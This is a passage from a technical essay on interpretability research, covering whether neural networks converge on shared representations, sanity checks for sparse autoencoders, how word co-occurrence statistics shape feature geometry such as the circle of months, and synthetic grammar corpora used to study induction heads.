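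In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used mKNN to support their proposal that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The researchers compare pictures and texts to these shadows, and propose that networks that learn from either will increasingly represent the world that produced both.

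In one test of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. In another, vision models processed pictures from Wikipedia while language models processed the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists agreed with those of the vision models, even though many of the vision models had never been trained on text.

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations tend to occur close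 together. In this world, the similarity that such a network assigns to events a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. This quantity depends only on the events, so networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from captions arrive at the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof doesn't cover such cases. More detailed captions raised the similarity scores, as one would expect if missing information limits the match. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise. They also point out that AI researchers often try to imitate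 human reasoning, which could make models alike for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world.

### Why bigger networks look more alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in each activation list.

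You can see why by filling each list with d random numbers that average zero and have a typical size of one. The inner product of a list with itself is a sum of d squares, which comes to about d. The inner product of two different lists is a sum of d positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is only √d. With 100 numbers per list, these sizes are about 100 and 10, and with 10,000 numbers they are about 10,000 and 100. The tables of any two wide random networks therefore both have large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and comparatively small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts this shared pattern as agreement.

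The size of the effect is easy to estimate. The squares of the n diagonal entries add up to about nd², and the squares of the roughly n² other entries add up to about n²d. Only the diagonals match, so two unrelated networks get a score of about

nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 items, the CKA score for two networks made of noise is 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.50 at a width of 1,024 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. A plot of these scores would appear to show the networks steadily converging, although they contain only noise. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA also approaches 1 as two networks with a fixed, partial overlap get wider, if the number of items stays the same.

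Width does not affect the chance level of mKNN, which is k / (n − 1) for k neighbours and n items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance is slightly less than 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported a score of 0.16, which is low but well above chance.

The other cause is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. More pairs mean more chances of a high score by luck, just as rolling ten dice instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one six from 17% to 84%. The inflation grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but it adds to the effect of width, and deeper networks are usually also wider.

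Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes by measuring what chance would produce:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one. Use the same shuffle for all layers, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
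4. Rescale the original score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and count negative results as zero.

Shai and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling which belief was paired with which input. Correcting for the threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose two wide networks score 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80, and two narrow ones score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.12. After the correction, the wide pair drops to 0.25 and the narrow pair to about 0.55.

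### What still converges after the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 204 pairs of models, made from 12 language models and 17 vision models. For several measures, they calculated the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after the correction. Unbiased CKA, in the table below, uses a formula that removes most of the effect of the diagonal. Procrustes similarity rotates one network's points onto the other's and measures how well they fit. It required a lot of computation, so they used only four of the vision models for it.

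| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | All similarities | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | Neighbour lists | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | Neighbour lists | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The measures that compare whole tables or positions lose much of their trend, while the neighbour measures keep theirs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which. Their claim that global convergence largely disappears is fair for unbiased CKA, but correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are still positive.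 The correction removes most of the evidence that large models become more alike globally as they improve, but it doesn't show that they have nothing in common globally, since all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a September 2026 reply by You, Jang and colleagues, accepts the correction but disputes what it means. mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN compares only close neighbours, while CKA compares all the items. CKA also takes account of how similar the items are, while mKNN counts only which items are neighbours. Either difference could explain why the trend is missing in CKA.

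To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this score rose with ability after the correction, much as mKNN did, and the two scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.97).

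They then made both measures stricter by requiring shared links to have similar lengths. After putting the distances in each network on a common scale, they multiplied each shared link by

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / t),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks and t is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for only 39% of a perfect match. At this setting, the neighbour measure kept 39% of its original value and the tree measure 35%. At 0.01, both kept less than 6%. Some decline is inevitable because the formula can only lower the scores. The more informative result is that the upward trend with ability also flattened, for both measures.

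You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. The finding about distances is well supported, and Gröger et al. had already found the same for distances between close neighbours. The claim about global structure is weaker than it sounds because it rests on minimum spanning trees, which always link each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of a tree's links are therefore as local as any that mKNN compares, which may explain much of the near-perfect correlation. All these results come from language model families released in 2022 and 2023, which are far behind today's frontier models.

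Many toy experiments test the overall geometry of a model's internal states, and the evidence that models converge on this property is weak. Shai and colleagues compared distances between internal states with distances between beliefs, and the factoring experiment counted dimensions and checked for right angles. Agreement between models on which points are neighbours can't confirm these results, because you can stretch and bend a set of points a good deal without changing which are closest to each other. Disagreement on distances doesn't refute them either, because two networks might both contain the triangle of beliefs from Mess3 but stretch it differently or store it among other information. A linear map fitted to each network could still recover the triangle.

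A toy experiment also compares a network with the truth, while a similarity score compares one network with another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that such scores can't establish what a network represents. The argument uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs both when you see a dog and when you see a horse in bad light, something has to explain why it represents dogs rather than dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Even a perfect similarity score between two networks could leave this question open for both. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses a state, which is closer to what researchers do when they trace a circuit.

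### Features that near-random directions also produce

Sparse autoencoders seem to allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can use them to look for the same feature in a toy network and a large model, but this only helps if the autoencoders find the features that are there. In the test with 3,200 planted features described earlier, three autoencoder designs recovered almost none when all the features were equally common. A fourth design, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 99.9%.

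*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports a more realistic version, in which a few features are common and most are rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. An autoencoder can reproduce most of the data by getting the common features right, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that it has found the rare ones.

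The researchers needed a different check for real language models. They trained autoencoders on activations from the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but prevented some of the autoencoders from learning properly. In one version, each feature's direction stayed fixed at its random starting value. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the usual quality scores reflect real features, these restricted autoencoders should score much worse.

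The soft-frozen ones did almost as well. One explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for its normally trained counterpart. Another scored 0.88 against 0.90 on interpretability, a test in which one AI model describes a feature and a second uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The scores were 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, in which researchers change a model's features for a word such as "Paris" so that its output places the city in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

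Results are more mixed for the fully frozen autoencoders, whose random directions never changed. One explained only 58% of the variance, and another scored about 0.6 on causal editing, clearly below the trained version. But when the researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept such as the sentiment of a review, a fully frozen autoencoder matched a trained one at 0.70. These autoencoders have at least 73,728 features, so some will track almost any concept by chance, just as some pair of layers will look similar if you compare enough of them.

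The soft-frozen autoencoders did learn something. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the gap between the soft-frozen and fully frozen versions shows that this movement matters. But in the synthetic test, a planted feature counted as recovered if an autoencoder's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By that standard, every soft-frozen direction still matches its random starting point.

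Suppose researchers plant a variable for grammatical number in a toy world, and an autoencoder finds a feature for it in the toy network. They then find a feature in Gemma with the same description and a good score. They can reasonably say that Gemma's activations carry information about grammatical number, because even a random direction can track only information that the activations contain. But the score doesn't yet show that Gemma represents grammatical number as a separate feature with that direction, which is what the researchers tested in the toy network. A failed search wouldn't show much either if the variable is rare, since the autoencoders missed most rare features even where the researchers had planted them.

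Researchers can use a soft-frozen autoencoder as a baseline for such claims. For instance, Levinson searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, starting from autoencoder features, and found five groups that passed the main test. If the same search using a soft-frozen autoencoder's near-random directions also produced about five, the groups would be poor evidence that Gemma has learned features of that kind.

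## Correlated features in natural data and the shapes of learned concepts

Even with perfect measurements, a conclusion from a toy world won't carry over to real models if the toy world lacks a property of natural data that determines what networks learn. The toy model of superposition is a good test of this, because in 2026 researchers kept its network and replaced its artificial data with word statistics from real text. The original conclusions held only in part.

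### Features that avoid each other

The network in the 2022 toy model by Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore it. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and in the main experiments the features are independent of one another. The network compresses x to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and reconstructs it as

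x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of the table W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest. Now suppose the network has a ReLU and only feature i is active, with the value 1. The network adds the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ to its reconstruction of every other feature j. If the two directions are roughly the same, this amount is positive and causes an error. If they are roughly opposite, it is negative and the ReLU sets the result to zero, so there is no error. A negative constant in b can also cancel a small positive amount. The network therefore does best when the directions are far apart. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another arrange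 themselves on a sphere.

The solutions were strikingly regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, and calculated what share of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. Two features that point in exactly opposite directions get 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 each. The shares clustered at a few fractions, which corresponded to exact shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. The toy verdict on shape was that features in superposition form regular polytopes, the family that includes regular polygons and polyhedra, because interference between features is noise and these shapes keep it low.

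Elhage and colleagues knew that real features are often correlated, and they ran small tests with pairs of features that were always active together. The network put the features in each pair at right angles if it had room. Otherwise it put them side by side, or merged them into a single direction when the features were active more often. But each feature in these tests was paired with only one other. In real text, the words that occur with a given word also occur with other words, and these links can form a larger pattern such as a calendar.

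Language models contain shapes that reflect such patterns. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. The toy model with independent features doesn't explain why January would lie next to February.

### The same autoencoder with words from Wikipedia

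Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They excluded common words such as prepositions, took the 10,000 most frequent of the rest, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. Each feature was the presence of a word, so the experimenters still knew every feature, but the correlations between features came from real text.

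Written out for one feature, the network's reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other words. If the words are independent, the sum carries no information about word i and the network has to suppress it. If they are correlated, the other words are evidence about word i, and the network can arrange its directions so that the interference pushes the reconstruction towards the right answer.

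An idealised calendar shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the values of twelve month features rise and fall smoothly over the year, each peaking in its own month, and that we measure them from their averages. In mid-January, January has the value 1, December and February have 0.87, and July has −1. The best linear autoencoder with two dimensions spaces the twelve directions evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. January's own signal then supplies only 1/6 of its reconstruction. December and February together supply 1/4, and July supplies another 1/6, because it is far below its average and its direction is opposite to January's. All the interference adds up to 5/6, so the total is exactly 1. More generally, when the data contain no more independent patterns than the network has dimensions, the interference on feature i in the best linear solution is

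(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ,

which is exactly the part of the feature that its own signal leaves out.

Prieto and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a small artificial calendar with twelve on-or-off features, one for each month. Each example had a hidden time of year, and months near that time were more likely to be on. When the network had fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the features instead formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the 2022 toy model. With twelve, every feature was at right angles to all the others, and the weights no longer contained any information about the calendar.

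The change at six dimensions makes sense because twelve features form six pairs. If January and July share a dimension and point in opposite directions, the network can recover exactly which of them is present, as long as they rarely occur together. When January is on, it pushes July's reconstruction below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The circle needs only two dimensions but is less precise, since the presence of January always makes February look somewhat present too. The data were the same throughout, so the shape depended on how many dimensions the network had as well as on the correlations.

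Weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours the arrangement that follows the correlations, much as a shortage of dimensions does. A network that filters out interference needs directions with a length of about one, so the sum is roughly the number of features it represents. If the network relies on helpful interference instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions. The two sums are about 12 and 2 for twelve months in two dimensions, and about 10,000 and 1,000 for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

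The Wikipedia experiments fit this account. An autoencoder with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning, into clusters such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, matching the circular pattern of correlations between the month words in the text. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay in the direction of the months they tend to appear with.

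The network used this arrangement to reconstruct "Christmas", for example. When "Christmas" was the only word present, the network reconstructed it at 0.2 instead of 1. In most of the real examples that contained it, related words such as "December" raised the reconstruction. If all twelve months appeared in the same block of text, perhaps in a table of dates, their contributions almost cancelled, so the network didn't wrongly reconstruct "Christmas". "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network could barely reconstruct it alone, but interference from related words improved the result in 81% of the examples that contained it. When those related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU kept the network from wrongly reconstructing it.

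The filtering that Elhage and colleagues described therefore still occurs in realistic data, often on the same word that benefits from interference. Filtering may even be more common than helpful interference. In one autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a purely linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU. Different groups of words also changed shape at different network sizes. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the network, the months moved to right angles first, while the rarer Roman numerals stayed in an ordered arrangement longer.

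Large models have far more dimensions but also far more to store, so this last result doesn't necessarily mean that circles disappear in them. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, or roughly 111 tokens per dimension, compared with ten words per dimension in the 1,000-dimensional autoencoder. The comparison is rough, because a language model doesn't need to remember every token at once and represents much besides tokens.

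### How correlations make networks agree

The features in the original toy model are independent, which also affects how much separately trained networks have in common. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in an input. They used three kinds of data: independent inputs, inputs in correlated pairs, and inputs where all the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours were often active together.

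With seven classes in two dimensions, networks trained on independent inputs arranged the classes differently depending on the random seed. Networks trained on correlated pairs shared part of the arrangement, and those trained on the cycle produced nearly the same one every time. Stevinson and colleagues also tested this agreement with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. Attacks designed for one network worked on another 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with pairs and 98% with the cycle.

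A toy world with independent features may therefore make learned concepts look more arbitrary than they are in natural data. This matters for the universality hypothesis because some disagreement between toy networks could result from the experimenter leaving out correlations. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, since the group-arithmetic networks in the previous section learned different representations even though their task had a rich structure.

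Knowing that two features are correlated is also not enough to predict the angle between them without knowing what the network does with them. In the paired condition of the experiment, Stevinson and colleagues found that features that were often active together ended up at right angles, which kept them from interfering. Prieto and colleagues found words that overlapped with the words they often appeared with, and the overlap was useful. The difference in tasks could explain this. Restoring a whole list of words is easier when one word is evidence for another, while picking the class with the most evidence is easier when the classes are kept apart.

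Stevinson and colleagues confirmed the link between weight decay and limited room in a more realistic network. They trained image classifiers with 384 dimensions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the internal representations. Increasing the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced this number from 29 to 6.

### Why the months form a circle

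Prieto and colleagues showed that a circle in the data can become a circle in the network, but they did not explain why the word statistics form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from the single assumption that how often two months appear near each other depends only on the interval between them. January and February should then appear near each other about as often as June and July.

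They began with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm assigns to words based on which words occur close together. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. Earlier work had shown that a common embedding algorithm approximately finds the strongest patterns in a table with the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)] ≈ log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)].

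An entry is positive if two words occur together more often than chance and negative if less often. The logarithm on the right is the same quantity that Huh and colleagues derived for pictures and captions in their idealised world.

If the assumption holds, each entry for a pair of months is some function C of the interval between them, counted around the year. Number the months from 0 to 11 and take a wave that completes k cycles per year. Multiplying the table by this wave gives

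Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

In words: the table returns the same wave, only rescaled by λₖ. The same is true of the sine wave with k cycles. These waves are therefore the table's basic patterns (its eigenvectors), whatever the exact form of C, and an embedding with enough dimensions places month i at

√(2λₖ/12) × (cos(2πki/12), sin(2πki/12))

for each k from 1 to 5, with one further coordinate for k = 6. The pair of coordinates for k = 1 traces a circle in calendar order. The others add faster ripples.

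C determines whether the circle dominates. Suppose, for example, that each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0.2 with each neighbour and −0.4 with the opposite season. The wave with one cycle per year then has λ₁ = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the wave that alternates from season to season has λ₂ = 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The seasons therefore lie at the corners of a square in calendar order, with a slight zigzag out of its plane. When the link between words weakens smoothly with distance in time, slow waves are stronger than fast ones, so the first two dimensions of the month embeddings show a circle and a third bends it into a saddle shape.

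The argument also covers sequences that don't wrap around. For historical years, Karkada and colleagues derived an open curve with ripples, and for geographic locations, a sheet whose main directions vary slowly across the territory. A few slow waves are enough to approximate a position along a line, which explains why researchers can often read off a year or a city's latitude from a model's activations with a linear map.

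To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in English Wikipedia, used the counts to estimate how quickly the link weakens as the interval grows, and predicted the shapes. They then compared the predictions with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B. For the months and for the years from 1700 to 2020, the predicted and observed curves looked very similar. This is stronger evidence than a circle fitted to Gemma's activations, because the prediction came from text. But the comparison with Gemma is largely visual, and even for word embeddings the theory usually predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

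One exception is the curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings, which has kinks around the two world wars. Wikipedia covers the wars far more than the years around them, so the text breaks the assumption there. Another is "May", which is out of place in the embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, "May" was out of place when the month was the whole prompt, but moved towards the circle when the prompt began with "The month of the year is". The theory can't describe this use of context because word embeddings have only one position for each word. Some of Gemma's structure also comes from splitting years into digit tokens, which makes the activations for 1735 and 1835 similar for reasons unrelated to history.

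### Removing the links between months

The months stayed on a circle in the right order even after Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months appear together. They describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in practice they left the text alone and set the entries for every pair of months in the table to the value expected by chance. The embeddings had 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, and they left out "May" when plotting the circle.

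Information about the order of the months remained in how often each month occurred with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues built a small table with only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again without direct links between months, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. The error shrank as they added more words, and it shrank faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

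They explain this with a latent variable, the time of year, that affects how often many words appear. The seasonal pattern in the table gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, but only 12 × 12 = 144 entries are for pairs of months. In a large enough vocabulary, changing those entries hardly affects the strongest patterns.

This gives the theory of natural latents some support from natural data. The model by Karkada and colleagues assumes that two words are independent once you know the time of year, which is the mediation condition. Their removal test shows that information about the season is spread over much of the vocabulary, as expected under the redundant information hypothesis. The strict redundancy condition fails for single words, since "beach" alone doesn't determine the month. But the condition could hold approximately for large groups of seasonal words, as it did for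 large batches of die rolls.

The removal test involved only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model on text without the sentences, so the test doesn't show that Gemma's circle would remain. A language model could also learn the order of the months from statements such as "April comes after March", which tables of word pairs don't capture.

### Chords and stars

A calendar has a simple symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the intervals between them unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument to many other symmetries. It proved that if a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence table for a family of words unchanged, the coordinates of the word embeddings are entries of that group's basic matrix representations. The networks trained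 on group arithmetic used the same kind of matrices, but they had to learn the group as their task, whereas here the symmetry comes from the text.

Storan and colleagues tested a new case on 371 chorales by Bach. There are 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords. Transposing a chord shifts all its notes equally, and inverting it mirrors the notes, turning major into minor. If neither operation changes how often chords occur near each other, the major and minor chords should form interleaved rings. The theory allows five kinds of ring, in which moving up a semitone turns the chord by one, two, three, four or five twelfths of a circle. Which ring is largest depends on the data. In Bach's music it was the five-twelfths ring, which puts chords a fifth apart next to each other, in the order known as the circle of fifths.

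Real chord statistics are only approximately symmetric. A perfectly symmetric table, which has 19 free numbers instead of 300, accounted for 82% of the variance in the real table. The predicted and learned chord positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The same rings appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, where the similarity was 0.91.

The night sky is a harder case, and the only one of the three that Storan and colleagues tested in a large language model. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) had found that most of the roughly 100-billion-parameter open models they studied contain a map of the sky. They described the map as a sphere and could decode the positions of stars and constellations from the models' activations with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees.

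The symmetry theory predicts more structure than a sphere. If the link between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the embedding should consist of spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what waves are to a circle. The three slowest harmonics are an object's coordinates in space and form the sphere, and faster ones should follow in order. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found this order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the positions matched the slowest harmonics with an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. For the next set of harmonics, the figures were 0.73 and 0.17. This is better evidence for the theory than an explanation of the sphere alone would have been, because the theory predicted a structure that the discoverers of the map had not reported.

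The link to text is weaker here than for the months. Storan and colleagues could not count word pairs in Mistral's training data, so they checked whether the similarities between its activations depended on the angle between objects. The average similarity at each angle accounted for 49% of the variance, so the activations have much of the required symmetry, but this doesn't show that it came from the text. For direct evidence, they used the four of 24 astronomy books whose word statistics correlated significantly with true positions in the sky. Embeddings from these books matched the sphere with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 by chance. Because the books were chosen for that correlation, the result shows that some texts carry the pattern but may not hold for astronomy writing in general. A general Wikipedia sample of 17 million words showed almost no such correlation. In simulations,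 embeddings from a text collection 32 to 64 times as large as the four books would have matched the sphere as well as Mistral does, and Mistral was plausibly trained on that much.

### Shape as a conditional prediction

Networks trained on natural word statistics still put features in superposition, and the ReLU still removed harmful interference, as in the 2022 toy model. But strongly correlated words formed circles and clusters instead of the toy model's regular polytopes. Elhage and colleagues had thought that superposition itself was likely to generalise, but had called their results on geometry and learning dynamics "much more uncertain".

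The statistics of the data help predict which shape a network learns. Sparse, independent features produce polytopes. Features on a cycle, such as the months, produce a circle when the co-occurrence of any two depends only on their distance around the cycle, provided the network has limited dimensions or is penalized for large weights. Researchers can check the co-occurrence condition by counting words before they examine a model. Without such a condition, the toy model would have predicted the wrong shape for the months in GPT-2, Mistral and Gemma, and nothing in the toy experiment would have revealed the error.

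Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words won't meet this condition. Months, chords and stars are convenient because each has an obvious system of positions. It is harder to say what would count as an equal shift for words such as "justice" or "deception". Hierarchies, such as animals and their species, need a different condition. Experiments that plant a ring in generated text test cause and effect more directly than counting words in existing text does.

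We also can't tell from a circle alone why a network formed it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions, using data in which no two numbers were correlated. It formed circles anyway, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation. In a similar experiment, a network that learned the compass directions between pairs of American cities formed an internal map of the country, and removing the map's coordinates reduced its accuracy from 98% to 22%. In language models, the circle of months may result from both the statistics of text and its usefulness for calculation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles to work out, for example, which month comes a given number of months after another. Word embeddings form the circle without any such task, so the statistics are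 sufficient, but they may not be the whole explanation in a model that also calculates with dates.

Researchers still disagree about whether "circle" is the right description. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes it for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Seven points in a circular order could lie on a continuous scale on which the model can represent times between two days, or they could be seven separate directions, like the spokes of a wheel, that the model mixes when the day is uncertain. Co-occurrence counts for the seven names can predict where the points lie, but they don't determine how the model uses the space between them.

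## Hierarchy and word frequency in synthetic text

A toy world without correlations gives the wrong shape for the months. A toy corpus can also lack nested structure, skewed word frequencies and burstiness, three other regularities of natural text that come up often in research on language models.

### Nesting, skew and bursts

In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". A writer can insert more phrases between "keys" and "are", and further phrases inside those, without changing the verb. Researchers often imitate this nested, or hierarchical, structure with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace a symbol with other symbols, each with a fixed probability. Here is a tiny one with a single symbol to replace, S:

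- S → x, with probability 1/2
- S → ( S ), with probability 1/4
- S → [ S ], with probability 1/4

It produces strings such as x, (x) and [(x)], in which every closing bracket matches its opening bracket.

A word chain, or n-gram model, instead picks each symbol by looking only at the few symbols just before it. Suppose a chain looks at one previous symbol and takes its probabilities from the grammar's output. After x, for example, the string ends half the time and continues with each kind of closing bracket a quarter of the time. This chain produces every pair of neighbouring symbols as often as the grammar does, but it can't match brackets, so it also produces (x] and ((x). A string is balanced only if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, d of each, and all the types match. The chance of this is

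Σ (1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ × (1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ × (1/2)ᵈ = 2/7,

where the sum runs over d = 0, 1, 2 and so on. About 29% of the chain's strings are therefore balanced, and most of those are just x. A chain with a longer memory does better on short strings, but brackets can be any distance apart.

Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/rᵅ, with α about 1. If α is 1 and the vocabulary has 1,000 words, the most common word makes up 13% of the text and the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up 9%.

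Burstiness means that words occur in clusters. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) gives the example of a medical term that is frequent in medical articles and rare in general texts. Burstiness is separate from Zipf's law, because shuffling all the words in a library would destroy the clusters but leave the frequencies unchanged.

### A grammar against a word chain

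Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, tested the effect of nesting with two synthetic corpora, which they designed to have similar surface statistics. For one, a grammar divided documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and sentences into subjects, verbs and objects. For the other, they used an n-gram process. They trained the same small transformer on each, with 17 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. They then compared the results with checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked three phenomena that other researchers had found in language models:

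- Induction heads continue repeated phrases. If A B appeared earlier and A appears again, they attend to the earlier B and make the model more likely to predict it.
- Function vectors are activations that summarise a task. If a prompt contains the pairs hot–cold and big–small, researchers can copy an activation from it into a prompt without examples, and the model becomes more likely to answer with an opposite.
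- The Hydra effect is a form of self-repair. When researchers remove one layer, a later layer contributes more to the right answer and makes up for part of the loss.

In the grammar model, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 6,000 training steps, and function vectors appeared at around the same time. The curve for induction heads resembled OLMo's but levelled off slightly earlier. The grammar model also showed a Hydra effect, first in its deeper layers and later in the middle ones, as in OLMo, though the effect was stronger than in OLMo. The model trained on the n-gram corpus showed none of the three.

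This overshoot is hard to interpret. Rohweder and colleagues measured how far the right answer's score at one layer dropped when they removed an earlier layer. If the later layer had fully compensated, the score would not have dropped. A large drop therefore seems to show that the later layer depends on the missing one, not that it repairs the damage.

### Whether nesting made the difference

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchical structure in the data explains all three phenomena. However, their corpora differ in more than nesting. The n-gram process picks token number t after the recent history h with probability

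P(t | h) ∝ 1 / (t + 1)^αₕ,

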